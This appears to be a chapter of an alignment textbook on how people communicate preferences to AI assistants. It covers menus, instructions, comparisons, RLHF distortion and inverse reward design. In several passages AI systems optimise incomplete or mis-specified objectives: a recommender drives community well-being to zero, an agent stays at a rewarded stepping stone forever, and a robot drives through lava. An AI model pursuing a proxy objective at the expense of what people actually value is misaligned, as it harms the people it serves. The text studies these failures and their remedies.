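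Now let $S'$ be a subset of $S$. The best reward in $S'$ is no higher than the best reward in $S$, so $V_\theta(S') \le V_\theta(S)$. Subtracting the smaller number leaves at least as much, so $x$ adds at least as much to $S'$ as to $S$. This inequality holds for every preference, so it still holds after averaging over the prior. $V$ is therefore submodular too.

At lunch, pasta alone satisfies three wishes. If the left switch already brings soup, putting pasta on the right switch adds only wish 6, because soup satisfies wishes 4 and 5.

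### Why the best policy is hard to find

Submodularity makes it easy to find a good policy, but finding the best one is still hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this with a reduction from maximum coverage, the standard problem of choosing $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. For example, a charity that can afford $k$ clinics may want to place them so that as many villages as possible are within reach of one.

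The charity can write its problem as an assistance game. The villages are the preferences, all equally likely, and the possible sites are the assistant's actions. The person has $k$ messages, which don't affect the reward. The reward is 1 if the site the assistant picks is within reach of her village, and 0 otherwise.

Any choice of $k$ sites gives a code whose value is the share of villages those sites reach. The assistant answers each message with a different site, and the person sends a message whose site reaches her village, if there is one. Conversely, any code gives a choice of sites that reaches a share of villages at least equal to the code's value, because the assistant has at most $k$ different answers and can satisfy only people whom one of those answers reaches. (If the assistant randomises, it can switch to a deterministic best response without lowering the code's value, and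 this takes little computation.) A fast method for finding good codes would therefore also be a fast method for placing clinics.

Feige, in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998), proved a limit on how well a fast method can do this. It is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything from collections in which no $k$ sets cover more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) plus a small margin. A fast method that always found a code worth at least 70% of the best could distinguish them, because its code would be worth at least 0.70 when full coverage was possible and little more than 0.63 at most otherwise. Such a method can exist only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

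The number $1 - 1/e$ comes from chance overlap. If $k$ sets each contain a fraction $1/k$ of the elements and overlap as random sets would, the probability that a given element is missing from all of them is $(1-1/k)^k$. As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/e$, or about 37%. It is hard for a fast algorithm to detect that a large collection contains $k$ such sets with no overlap.

This result matters less for small channels, because it concerns the worst case and requires the number of messages to grow with the game. With two switches and 1,000 dishes, a computer can check all 499,500 pairs of dishes almost instantly. With ten buttons, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten dishes, which is too many to check. The difficulty comes from choosing both halves of the code together, since each player's best response to the other is quick to compute.

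### Greedy choice and alternating best responses

The simplest fast procedure is greedy choice, which builds the policy one pair at a time, always adding the pair that raises $V$ the most. In the lunch example, it starts with soup, which satisfies four wishes. Adding either rice or pasta then satisfies one more, for a value of 5/6. The best code has a value of 1 and does not use soup. Greedy choice misses it because it never removes a dish it has chosen.

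Another natural procedure is to let the players take turns. The person plays her best response to the assistant's current policy, the assistant plays its best response to her new policy, and so on. The value never falls, since neither of them would make a change that lowered it, but it can stop rising before it reaches the best possible value.

Suppose they start where greedy choice ended, with soup on left and rice on right. The person must press right for wish 1 and left for wishes 4 and 5. She has no reason to prefer either switch for wishes 2 and 3, which both dishes satisfy, or for wish 6, which neither does. What happens next depends on how she breaks these ties:

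| | Run that stays at 5/6 | Run that reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| She presses left for wishes | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| She presses right for wishes | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Assistant's best answer to left | Soup (satisfies 4 of 5) | Pasta (satisfies 3 of 3) |
| Assistant's best answer to right | Rice (satisfies 1 of 1) | Rice (satisfies 3 of 3) |
| Value | 5/6 | 1 |

In the run that stays at 5/6, the assistant ends up with the policy it started with, so nothing will ever change if the human always breaks her ties in the same way. If both players instead break every tie by tossing a fair coin, they have a 5/16 chance of finding the perfect code in each round, and about a 2% chance of still being at 5/6 after ten rounds.

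Coin tosses help only when there are ties. Suppose the person likes soup slightly better, so that soup is still worth 1 when it satisfies a wish but rice and pasta are worth 0.9. If the assistant responds to left with soup and to right with rice, she now strictly prefers to press left for wishes 2 and 3. Soup is then the assistant's best response to left, however she breaks the remaining tie for wish 6. The players stay at a value of about 0.82, although using rice for one message and pasta for the other would give 0.9.

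A designer who can compute $V$ directly can start from soup and rice and try replacing one dish at a time. Replacing soup with pasta raises the value from 0.82 to 0.9. The two players can't find this improvement by taking turns, because the value rises only if the person changes which switch she presses at the same time as the assistant changes the dish.

### What the fast procedures guarantee

Greedy choice has a guarantee when messages are free and interchangeable, as the two lunch switches are. The target is then $V_k$, the value of the best $k$ actions. Suppose greedy choice has so far reached a value of $V(S)$. Adding all $k$ of the best actions at once would close the whole gap $V_k - V(S)$. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least as much, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of the gap by itself. Greedy choice picks an action that does at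 least as well. After $k$ picks, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of $V_k$, and so

$$V_{\text{greedy}} \ \ge\ \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right) V_k.$$

This guarantee is 75% of the best value for two messages, 70% for three and 65% for ten, and it falls towards $1 - 1/e$ as $k$ grows. The lunch result of 5/6 is above the 75% guaranteed for two messages. Filmus, Schwartz and Smal (2024), in *Separating Coverage and Submodular*, credit the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee to a 1978 result by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, and note that it is tight both for maximum coverage and for submodular functions in general. So for free messages, greedy choice does about as well in the worst case as any fast method can.

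The guarantee is weaker when it matters which message goes with which action. Suppose a kitchen has a large hatch and a small one. A person wants either tea or toast, with equal probability, and her message is the hatch where she waits. A cup fits through both hatches, but a plate fits only through the large one, so the best policy serves toast at the large hatch and tea at the small one. If tea is slightly better from the large hatch because it spills less there, greedy choice starts by assigning tea to that hatch. The small hatch can then serve only tea too, so the person can never get toast, and the policy achieves about half the value of the best one.

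The greedy policy is worth at least half as much as the best policy. When each greedy step chose an action for a message, the best policy's action for that message was also available, so the message-action pair it chose added at least as much value as the best policy's pair would have. By submodularity, the best policy's pair would add no more than that to the finished greedy policy. Adding all the best policy's pairs to the greedy policy would therefore at most double its value, and the result would be worth at least as much as the best policy.

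A more elaborate method gets back to $1 - 1/e$ in the general case. It temporarily lets the assistant mix its answers, so each message has weights that add up to 1 across the actions. When rewards are 0 or 1, a preference's score is the total weight on the message-action pairs that satisfy it, capped at 1. A computer can quickly find the weights with the highest average score, even in a large game. That score is at least the value of the best policy, because an ordinary policy is the case where each message has all its weight on one action.

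The method then turns the weights back into a policy by randomly drawing one action for each message, using the weights as probabilities. If a preference has a total weight of 1 across $k$ messages, the chance that no draw satisfies it is at most $(1-1/k)^k$. A similar calculation covers other totals, and on average the policy keeps at least $1 - 1/e$ of the score. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues take this approach, with a more general rounding step, from earlier work on submodular functions. They build their algorithms for repeated play on it.

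In the lunch example, the weights could come out as half rice and half pasta on each switch, since every wish then has a total weight of 1. Half the time, the draw assigns different dishes to the two switches, for a value of 1. The rest of the time, it assigns the same dish to both, for a value of 1/2. The average value is 3/4, but a designer can draw several times and keep the best policy.

When rewards can fall between 0 and 1, the method first splits each preference into conditions that are either true or false. Suppose a person values three pairs at 1, 0.6 and 0.1. The value of a set to her is 0.4 if it contains the best pair, plus 0.5 if it contains at least one of the best two, plus 0.1 if it contains any of the three. The method can then treat each condition like a preference with rewards of 0 and 1.

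### An extra message can be worth more than the one before

Submodularity implies that each additional button on a device is worth less than the one before, as long as the earlier buttons keep their meanings. This may not hold if the designer reassigns all the buttons whenever she adds one.

Suppose there are nine equally likely wishes and four dishes. Stew satisfies wishes 1 to 3, curry satisfies 4 to 6, and salad satisfies 7 to 9. A mixed platter satisfies wishes 1, 2, 4 and 7.

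| Messages | Best dishes | Wishes satisfied | Wishes satisfied by greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platter | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Stew and curry | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | Stew, curry and salad | 9 | 8 |

Under the best code, the second message adds two wishes and the third adds three. The platter is the best single dish, but it gets in the way of the three specialised dishes, which reach their full value only when all three are available. Greedy choice keeps the platter, so its gains are 4, 2 and 2. Greedy gains can never increase from one step to the next.

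A designer who adds a second button and sees little improvement should therefore not conclude that a third would add even less, though the gain from a third is limited. By submodularity, the losses from dropping each of the best $k+1$ actions alone sum to no more than the total value of those actions, so the smallest loss is at most $1/(k+1)$ of that value. Dropping the action with the smallest loss leaves $k$ actions that keep at least $k/(k+1)$ of the value. So when messages are free and interchangeable, going from $k$ to $k+1$ messages raises the best value by at most a fraction $1/k$. Going from two messages to three can add up to half, and in this example it adds exactly half.

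### Menus

A menu is a code in which each message requests one of the listed options, and the person can read what the assistant will do in response. Choosing $k$ options for a menu is the same problem as choosing the assistant's answers to $k$ free messages, and $V(S)$ is the average value to her of her favourite option on the menu. It is safe to assume that she knows what each message will bring when she has a menu, though this was doubtful for unlabelled switches.

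Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, study systems that recommend products. Such a system can use a list of options as a menu, where the person gets whatever she picks, or as a question, where the system learns from her pick and then recommends whatever now looks best, even if it wasn't on the list. Using a list as a question is worth at least as much as using it as a menu, because the system can always recommend the option she picked.

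The difference can be large. One of their examples has five options, each with scores on two attributes. The person's preference is the weight she puts on the first attribute, with the rest going on the second. This weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she has to choose between (0, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.3) as a menu, the average value is only 0.507, but it rises to 0.673 if the system treats her choice as the answer to a question and then recommends another option. If she picks (0, 0.75), she probably cares more about the second attribute, and the system can recommend (0.35, 0.68). If she picks (0.5, 0.3), it can recommend (1, 0).

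Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if the person always picks her favourite, the best menu of $k$ options is also a best question with $k$ options, so at the optimum there is no trade-off between serving her now and learning about her. Any question can be turned into a menu by replacing each option with what the system would recommend after she picked it. She can still choose what she would have got from the question, and she may like another option better, so the menu is worth at least as much as the question. In the example, the new menu contains (0.35, 0.68) and (1, 0), and its value is 0.674. No other pair has a higher value, either as a menu or as a question.

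The replacement step is a round of alternating best responses, in which the system responds to the person's picks with a new list and she picks again from it. Viappiani and Boutilier call repeating this step query iteration. They find that in practice it reaches near-optimal lists much faster than greedy choice does, but it has no guarantee of quality. The final list can also depend on the first one, so they try several ways of choosing the first list.

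The same argument shows that a system gains nothing from asking about options that don't exist, because the replacement step exchanges any hypothetical option for a real one at no loss. The result also saves computation, because the system can evaluate a menu by comparing the options on it, whereas evaluating a question directly requires finding the best recommendation after each possible answer. With 1,000 products there are about 166 million menus of three, but greedy choice needs to evaluate only about 3,000 lists. Because of submodularity, an option's gain never rises as the list grows, so the system can skip any option whose gain in an earlier step was below the best current gain. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a system that builds lists greedily for people who want to know how they could change an automated decision about them.

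A best question is not always a good menu. In another of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, a buyer is either a video editor, who cares only about processor speed, or a traveller, who cares only about battery life. The four laptops score as follows:

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

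Any two laptops make a perfect question, because each type of buyer picks a different one, which reveals her type. But some pairs make much better menus than others. A system that lists the two products with the highest average values would show B and C, a menu worth only 0.6. Greedy choice starts with B or C and then adds the laptop that suits the other type of buyer, which gives 0.8. The best menu is A and D, worth 1, although neither would be the best choice if the shop could show only one laptop.

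These results assume that only one question comes before the final recommendation. They also depend on how the person makes mistakes. If every wrong option has the same small chance of being her pick, the best menu of at most $k$ options is still a best question of at most $k$ options. In a logistic model, where she confuses close options more often than distant ones, the best menu may fall short of the best question, but only by a bounded amount. If she picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when they differ by 0.1, the shortfall for lists of two is less than 0.03. If her error rate falls to 27% only when the options differ by 1, the best menu in the five-option example is worth 0.555, and the best question is a different pair worth 0.570. The system could get 0.55 by recommending a single option without asking, so neither list helps much at that noise level.

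Mistakes can also make a longer menu worse. Suppose a printed menu replaces the lunch switches, and the person has a 10% chance of accidentally picking each dish that does not suit her wish. A menu of rice and pasta is worth 0.9. Adding soup lowers the value to 0.87, because it gives people with wishes 1 and 6 a second dish to pick by mistake and does not help the others, whose chance of a mistake stays at 10%. The 75% guarantee for greedy choice with two options does not hold in this model, because it requires that adding an option never lowers the value. Viappiani and Boutilier instead recommend a randomised version of greedy choice, which guarantees an average of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the best value.

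## What kind of message to ask the person for

A menu lets the person ask for one thing now. She could instead use her message to tell the assistant something about her preferences, which it can apply again later. Which use is better depends on how many choices remain.

Suppose an assistant cooks for someone who can send it only one bit. Today's dish depends only on whether she likes spice, and the next $H$ dishes depend only on whether she likes salt. The assistant knows neither preference. A correct choice scores 1, and a guess scores 1/2 on average. If she uses the bit to give an instruction for today ("make the curry"), the expected total is $1 + H/2$. If she uses it to say whether she likes salt, the expected total is $1/2 + H$. The two messages are equally good when $H$ is 1, and the one about salt is better when $H$ is larger.

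This assumes that the assistant always applies the general statement correctly. If it gets only 75% of the later dishes right, because it misjudges which ones count as salty, the total falls to $1/2 + 0.75H$ and the statement gives the higher total only when $H$ exceeds 2.

### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies the same trade-off with a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, which makes nine kinds. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and the third colour and third texture make no difference. A tourist visits patches of three different mushrooms and picks one from each patch. The guide sees only the first patch and sends one message, either an instruction to take a particular kind of mushroom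 or a description of one feature's value, such as "green is +2".

If the tourist makes $n$ choices in all, the guide scores a message by

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}},$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the patch she can see and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over patches she can't. A tourist who takes messages literally follows an instruction whenever that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. An instruction to take the best mushroom in view therefore earns 1.75 on average in the first patch, which is the maximum, but only 0.44 in each later one. The message "green is +2" earns about 1.28 in every patch. Over two patches the description is already ahead, by 2.55 to 2.19.

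Instructions become more useful relative to descriptions when there are more mushrooms to choose from, because an instruction can always single out the best mushroom, while a description of one feature often leaves several candidates.

Sumers and colleagues then tested whether people choose their messages this way. They recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each participant advised 28 tourists, choosing from drop-down lists of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, for a total of 2,772 messages. The tourists would visit one, two or four patches. Participants preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others, and nearly all participants used both.

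The experiment also compared ways of reading these messages. A pragmatic assistant reads a message on the assumption that the person chose it to help, so it asks which preferences would have made this message the best one to send. Here, the answer depends on how far ahead the person was thinking. The pragmatic assistants differed in what they knew or assumed about this:

| How the assistant read the message | Average reward in an unseen patch | Reward lost over 25 choices while learning |
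|---|---|---|
| No message | not measured | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatically, assuming one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatically, assuming four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatically, knowing the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatically, inferring the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

In the simulations behind the right-hand column, the assistant also learned from its own picks, and one message from a person cut its losses by about a fifth. The assistant that had to infer the number of patches did slightly better in unseen patches than the one that knew it, apparently because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. All the rewards are far below the 1.75 that an assistant with full knowledge could earn.

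The gain from pragmatic reading came entirely from instructions. Pragmatic reading raised the reward by 0.42 for each instruction, because a literal assistant learns nothing from "take the spotted green one" about patches without that mushroom. It lowered the reward by 0.07 for descriptions, because it gave the stated values less than full weight. It assumed the guide would exaggerate whenever that would steer the tourist better, for example by saying spots are worth +2, but participants nearly always told the truth. By these figures, an assistant that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97.

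The experiment's conditions favoured descriptions because the participants knew the exact value of every feature and both sides understood every phrase in the same way. But someone who can't say what she likes about a dish may still be able to point to the dish.

### One model for many kinds of message

People also communicate by comparing two options or correcting what the assistant is doing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such messages as choices that the person makes, more or less well, in favour of what she wants. To interpret a message, the assistant needs two things. One is the choice set $C$, which contains everything she could have done instead. The other is the grounding $\psi$, which turns each option into behaviour by the assistant, since a sentence or a push has no reward of its own. If $r(\xi)$ is the reward she gets from a course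 of behaviour $\xi$, the probability that she chooses $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best. The assistant uses the probability of her choice in Bayes' rule in place of the human policy. With two options, the formula for this probability is the logistic model from the discussion of menus.

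The table gives the choice set and grounding for a robot that has to cross a room. Its entries follow Jeon and colleagues, except for the description, which follows Sumers and colleagues.

| Message | Choice set | Grounding | What the assistant can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two routes | The two routes | The route she picks | She likes this route at least as much as the other |
| Correction by a push | Every push she could have given | The robot's route, bent smoothly through the new position | She prefers this route to the other bent ones |
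| Instruction ("avoid the rug") | Every instruction she could have given | A random route that obeys it | Routes that obey it are better on average than those that obey other instructions |
| Description ("I hate dirty rugs") | Every description she could have given | The choices the robot would make after hearing it | Those choices suit her, including in other rooms |
| Written objective | Every objective she could have written | What the robot would do in the tests she had in mind | That behaviour was good in those tests |

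A message can't show how the person feels about anything that all the options have in common. For example, if both routes in a comparison end at the right place, the comparison can't show that the person cares about getting there.

The thermostat from earlier shows how the choice set affects what the assistant learns. Take $\beta = 1$, measure the squared loss in degrees, and suppose the assistant asks the person to compare 19 and 21 degrees. If her ideal temperature is $\theta$ degrees, the formula gives

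$$P(\text{picks } 21) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(\theta-20)}},$$

so a person whose ideal is 20.5 picks 21 with probability 0.88. Her answer roughly tells the assistant which half of the scale she is in, so the typical error is about 1.2 degrees, as it was with two messages.

Now suppose the assistant lets her correct the setting with a dial. The choice set is every position of the dial, and the probability of a setting $a$ is proportional to $e^{-(a-\theta)^2}$. This is a bell curve around her ideal with a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees, so the assistant can copy her setting and be off by about that much. The correction is more informative because she picks from the whole scale. (This takes $\beta$ to be the same in both cases. If she is clumsier with dials than with questions, the advantage shrinks.)

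The choice set also explains why an assistant shouldn't just do the least that satisfies an instruction. A robot can obey "do not go into the water" by standing still. But if the person had wanted it to stand still, she could have said so, and an assistant whose choice set includes that message will infer that she probably wanted something else.

If several messages are independent given her preferences, the assistant multiplies their probabilities. It can also choose which type of message to ask for next. In simulated navigation tasks, Jeon and colleagues had the assistant ask at each step for a demonstration or a comparison, whichever would rule out more candidate preferences. Demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons later. A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so it rules out many candidates at once, but further demonstrations soon added little. Comparisons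 were slower but could settle the remaining details. The simulated people never made mistakes, and the experiment counted both types of message as equal effort. This favors demonstrations, since showing someone how to do a task usually takes more effort than answering a question.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong choice set

In a comparison, the assistant knows the options because it supplied them, but for most other messages it has to assume which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. An assistant that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

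The same thing can happen with the thermostat. Suppose a lock stops the dial at 21 degrees, but the assistant can set any temperature. Barring slips, everyone whose ideal is between 21 and 24 will turn the dial to 21. An assistant that knows about the lock should then set the heating to 22.5. One that doesn't will leave it at 21, and its average loss for these people will be four times as high.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds where a robot learned from a person's route to a goal, with patches of lava on the way. They measured regret, here the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. Reaching the goal was worth 2. In the median case the regret was 0, whatever the type of error, because the robot's beliefs didn't change enough to alter its route. The averages differed a lot:

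| The best route was available to | The robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| The person, and the robot knew it | Left out some of her real options | 0.04 |
| The person, and the robot knew it | Added options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| The person, and the robot knew it | Did both | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's imagined person | Added options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| Only the robot's imagined person | Did both | 2.06 |

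The high figure in the bottom row comes from a few disastrous cases. Suppose the person can manage only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she picks the slightly better one. The robot leaves out her other option and wrongly assumes she could have taken several shorter, safer routes. Her choice is the worst of the routes the robot considers, so the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava.

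Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors are harmless on average. If the person would send the same message from either choice set, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, the expected regret is zero. This is because each harmful mistake is offset by a reverse mistake that helps by the same amount.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to assume a large choice set, because this makes the disastrous cases less likely. But it doesn't help in the peanuts example, where the assistant goes wrong by assuming the shopper chose from more options than she noticed. It also doesn't help in their one experiment with a realistic human bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and its regret was 0.67. When an assistant can't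 tell which options a person noticed, it may do better to show her the options and ask her to compare them.

### Comparisons from many people

Developers commonly collect comparisons to train language models. A single comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. Benavoli and colleagues also raise the problem of incomparable options.

If one person makes the same comparison many times, the assistant can infer the strength of her preference from how consistently she chooses. Someone who picks tea over coffee 55% of the time has a weak preference, and someone who does so 99% of the time has a strong one. This fails when many people each answer only once, because a 55% majority for tea might mean that everyone slightly prefers tea, or that 55% of people love tea and the rest love coffee.

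Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can lose when one model serves everybody. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and all users compare answers by the logistic rule with the same $\beta$. The distortion of a learning method, which is at best 1, is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over populations.

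For example, suppose 40% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 60% value B at 0.4 and A at 0. With $\beta = 5$, the first group almost always picks A, and the second picks B about 88% of the time. A then wins 47% of the comparisons, so a method that follows the majority chooses B. But A's average utility is 0.40 and B's is 0.24, so the best policy has 1.67 times the average utility of the learned one.

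No method can rule out losses of this kind. If each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This bound is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 for $\beta = 5$, so in the second case there are populations for which the method gets less than 40% of the best average utility. The bound gets worse as people become more reliable because consistent choices contain less information about the strength of a preference.

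Above this limit, the guarantee depends on the learning rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a single set of rewards to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from one person, and then maximises it. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. Suppose A beats both B and C with 55% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. If the data contain each pair equally often, RLHF gives B the highest reward, because B wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins only 55%. NLHF chooses A. With the same preferences, RLHF also chooses A if the data seldom pair B with C.

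Without further constraints, the distortion of NLHF matches the lower bound, and that of RLHF is at least about twice as large when $\beta$ is large. In practice, the trained model usually has to stay close to the model it started from, which widens the gap. The distortion of NLHF is still at most roughly $\beta/2$, while that of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or have no limit if the two answers in each comparison are chosen in a correlated way. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

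These are worst cases, so they do not show that RLHF serves any actual population badly. They also concern a single policy used for many people. An assistant that learns about one person from her own comparisons doesn't have this problem if she answers enough of them.

### Objectives that leave something out

A person can also write down what she wants and let the assistant maximise it. A written objective covers far more situations than an instruction, but she will rarely think of everything she cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when she can state only some of what she cares about.

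In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and her utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. She can include only $J$ attributes in the assistant's objective, with $J < L$, and the assistant keeps changing the world to increase that objective for as long as it can.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes can't fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The designer tells it to maximise revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. If it reduces the other two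 equally, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, with all four attributes at 5. But revenue and engagement can still increase, so the system continues until they reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which lowers utility to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, it ends this way, with every unmentioned attribute at its lowest possible value. The damage in the example is limited because the lowest value is zero, but it can be far worse when attributes can fall much further. Suppose someone cares about how cheap her holiday is, $x$, and how restful it is, $y$, both measured from some baseline. The assistant can trade one for the other at a constant rate, so $x + y = 0$, and her utility is $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$. At the baseline, her utility is −2. If she asks only for a cheap holiday, the assistant raises $x$ to 3 and her utility falls to about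 −20. At $x = 5$ it is about −148. Her utility falls because savings can add at most 1 to it in total, while each unit of rest lost lowers it by more than the one before.

The general theorem makes this exact. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising an incomplete objective will push her down to that level or below it, whichever attributes she mentioned, as long as an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad. The theorem assumes that the assistant never stops optimising, so it has little bearing on one that makes modest improvements and then halts.

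An objective can also go wrong when it rewards something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can go through a stepping stone to reach a goal worth a large reward $M$, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The written objective is correct except that it also gives $M/20$ for being at the stepping stone. The agent then does best by the written objective if it stays there forever instead of reaching the goal.

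Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work in their model, assuming smooth functions, diminishing returns and a convex resource constraint. In the simplest, the assistant leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in the stated objective is a real gain. This may achieve little, though. In the content example, all the resources are already in use, so a system allowed to change only revenue and engagement can't improve anything, and utility stays at 16. It is also hard to build an assistant that avoids changing things nobody has listed.

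The person can also revise the objective as the world changes. This does not help if the assistant can be arbitrarily wasteful, and in the worst case she should switch it off at once. But if the assistant lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise a stated one, she can name the attributes that currently give her the most extra utility for the resources they use. Each small step then leaves her better off, as long as she updates the objective often enough. In the content example, the designer was right to name revenue and engagement at the start but left them in place too long.

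Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the person names only the attributes that give her the most and the least extra utility for the resources they use, and the assistant keeps everything else fixed. In the content example, she could first name revenue and diversity, which the assistant would move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, for a utility of 18. Naming engagement and well-being next would raise utility to 20. Two short messages do better here than any single objective that mentions two attributes, but she must be able to see the current state and judge what matters most in it.

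### Reading a written objective as evidence

The assistant can also guard against omissions by treating the objective as one more message. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. Her objective works well on the terrain she has in mind, but it doesn't penalise lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it will drive straight through if it takes the objective literally.

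Inverse reward design applies the choice model to the engineer. Her choice set is every objective she could have written, and each objective stands for the behaviour it would produce in the environments she was designing for. If $r^*$ is what she really wants and $\tilde r$ is what she wrote, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r\,]\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the robot's behaviour under $\tilde r$ in those environments. None of them contained lava. An engineer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would have been equally happy with the same objective, so the objective reveals nothing about lava, and the robot keeps whatever uncertainty it had before.

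A robot that is uncertain about the lava may still drive through it. Suppose taking a detour loses 2 points and crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities. With a more pessimistic prior, in which −10 and 0 are equally likely, the average would be −5 and even the robot that maximises expected reward would take the detour. In their simulations, the cautious robot did substantially better than the literal one. The approach can also work when the engineer hasn't built a lava detector, because the robot can reason from its raw sensor readings.

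Such a robot will also avoid harmless novelties, and the natural way to make it less cautious is to give it more messages. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate objective for each environment and combines them as separate pieces of evidence, so she never has to find a single objective that works in all of them.

The messages can also differ in type. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm that must move efficiently and keep suitable distances from a person and a table. The designer writes an objective that works in two test scenes, but many of the 1,371 candidate objectives fit that behaviour equally well, and some of them bring the arm too close to the person in other scenes. She then improves one of the arm's movements by hand and answers one comparison. Every candidate consistent with all three messages produces the right movement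 in all four scenes.

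## When the message is itself an action with a cost or an effect

Suppose the right lunch switch has become stiff, so pressing it costs the person $c$, measured in satisfied lunches, while pressing the left one is still free. The rice-and-pasta code, with rice on the left, makes her press the stiff switch for three of the six wishes, so it is worth $1 - c/2$. She and the kitchen could save effort by assigning soup to the free switch and keeping pasta on the stiff one. Soup satisfies wishes 2 to 5, so she presses the stiff switch only for wish 6, and wish 1 goes unsatisfied. That code is worth $(5-c)/6$.

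At $c = 1/2$, both codes are worth 0.75. Above that, soup by default is better. At $c = 1$, pasta is no longer worth the effort even for wish 6, so the best code no longer uses the stiff switch. As the cost rises, the best code reserves the costly message for fewer wishes.

The players may not reach the better code. Suppose $c = 0.8$ and they are still using rice and pasta. For wishes 4 to 6, the person keeps pressing the stiff switch because 0.2 is better than 0, and pasta is still the kitchen's best answer. Neither player gains by changing alone, so they can stay at a value of 0.6, although soup by default would give 0.7. Removing the switches and serving soup every day would still give 0.67, so a costly channel can leave two players worse off than no channel.

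### Paperclips and staples again

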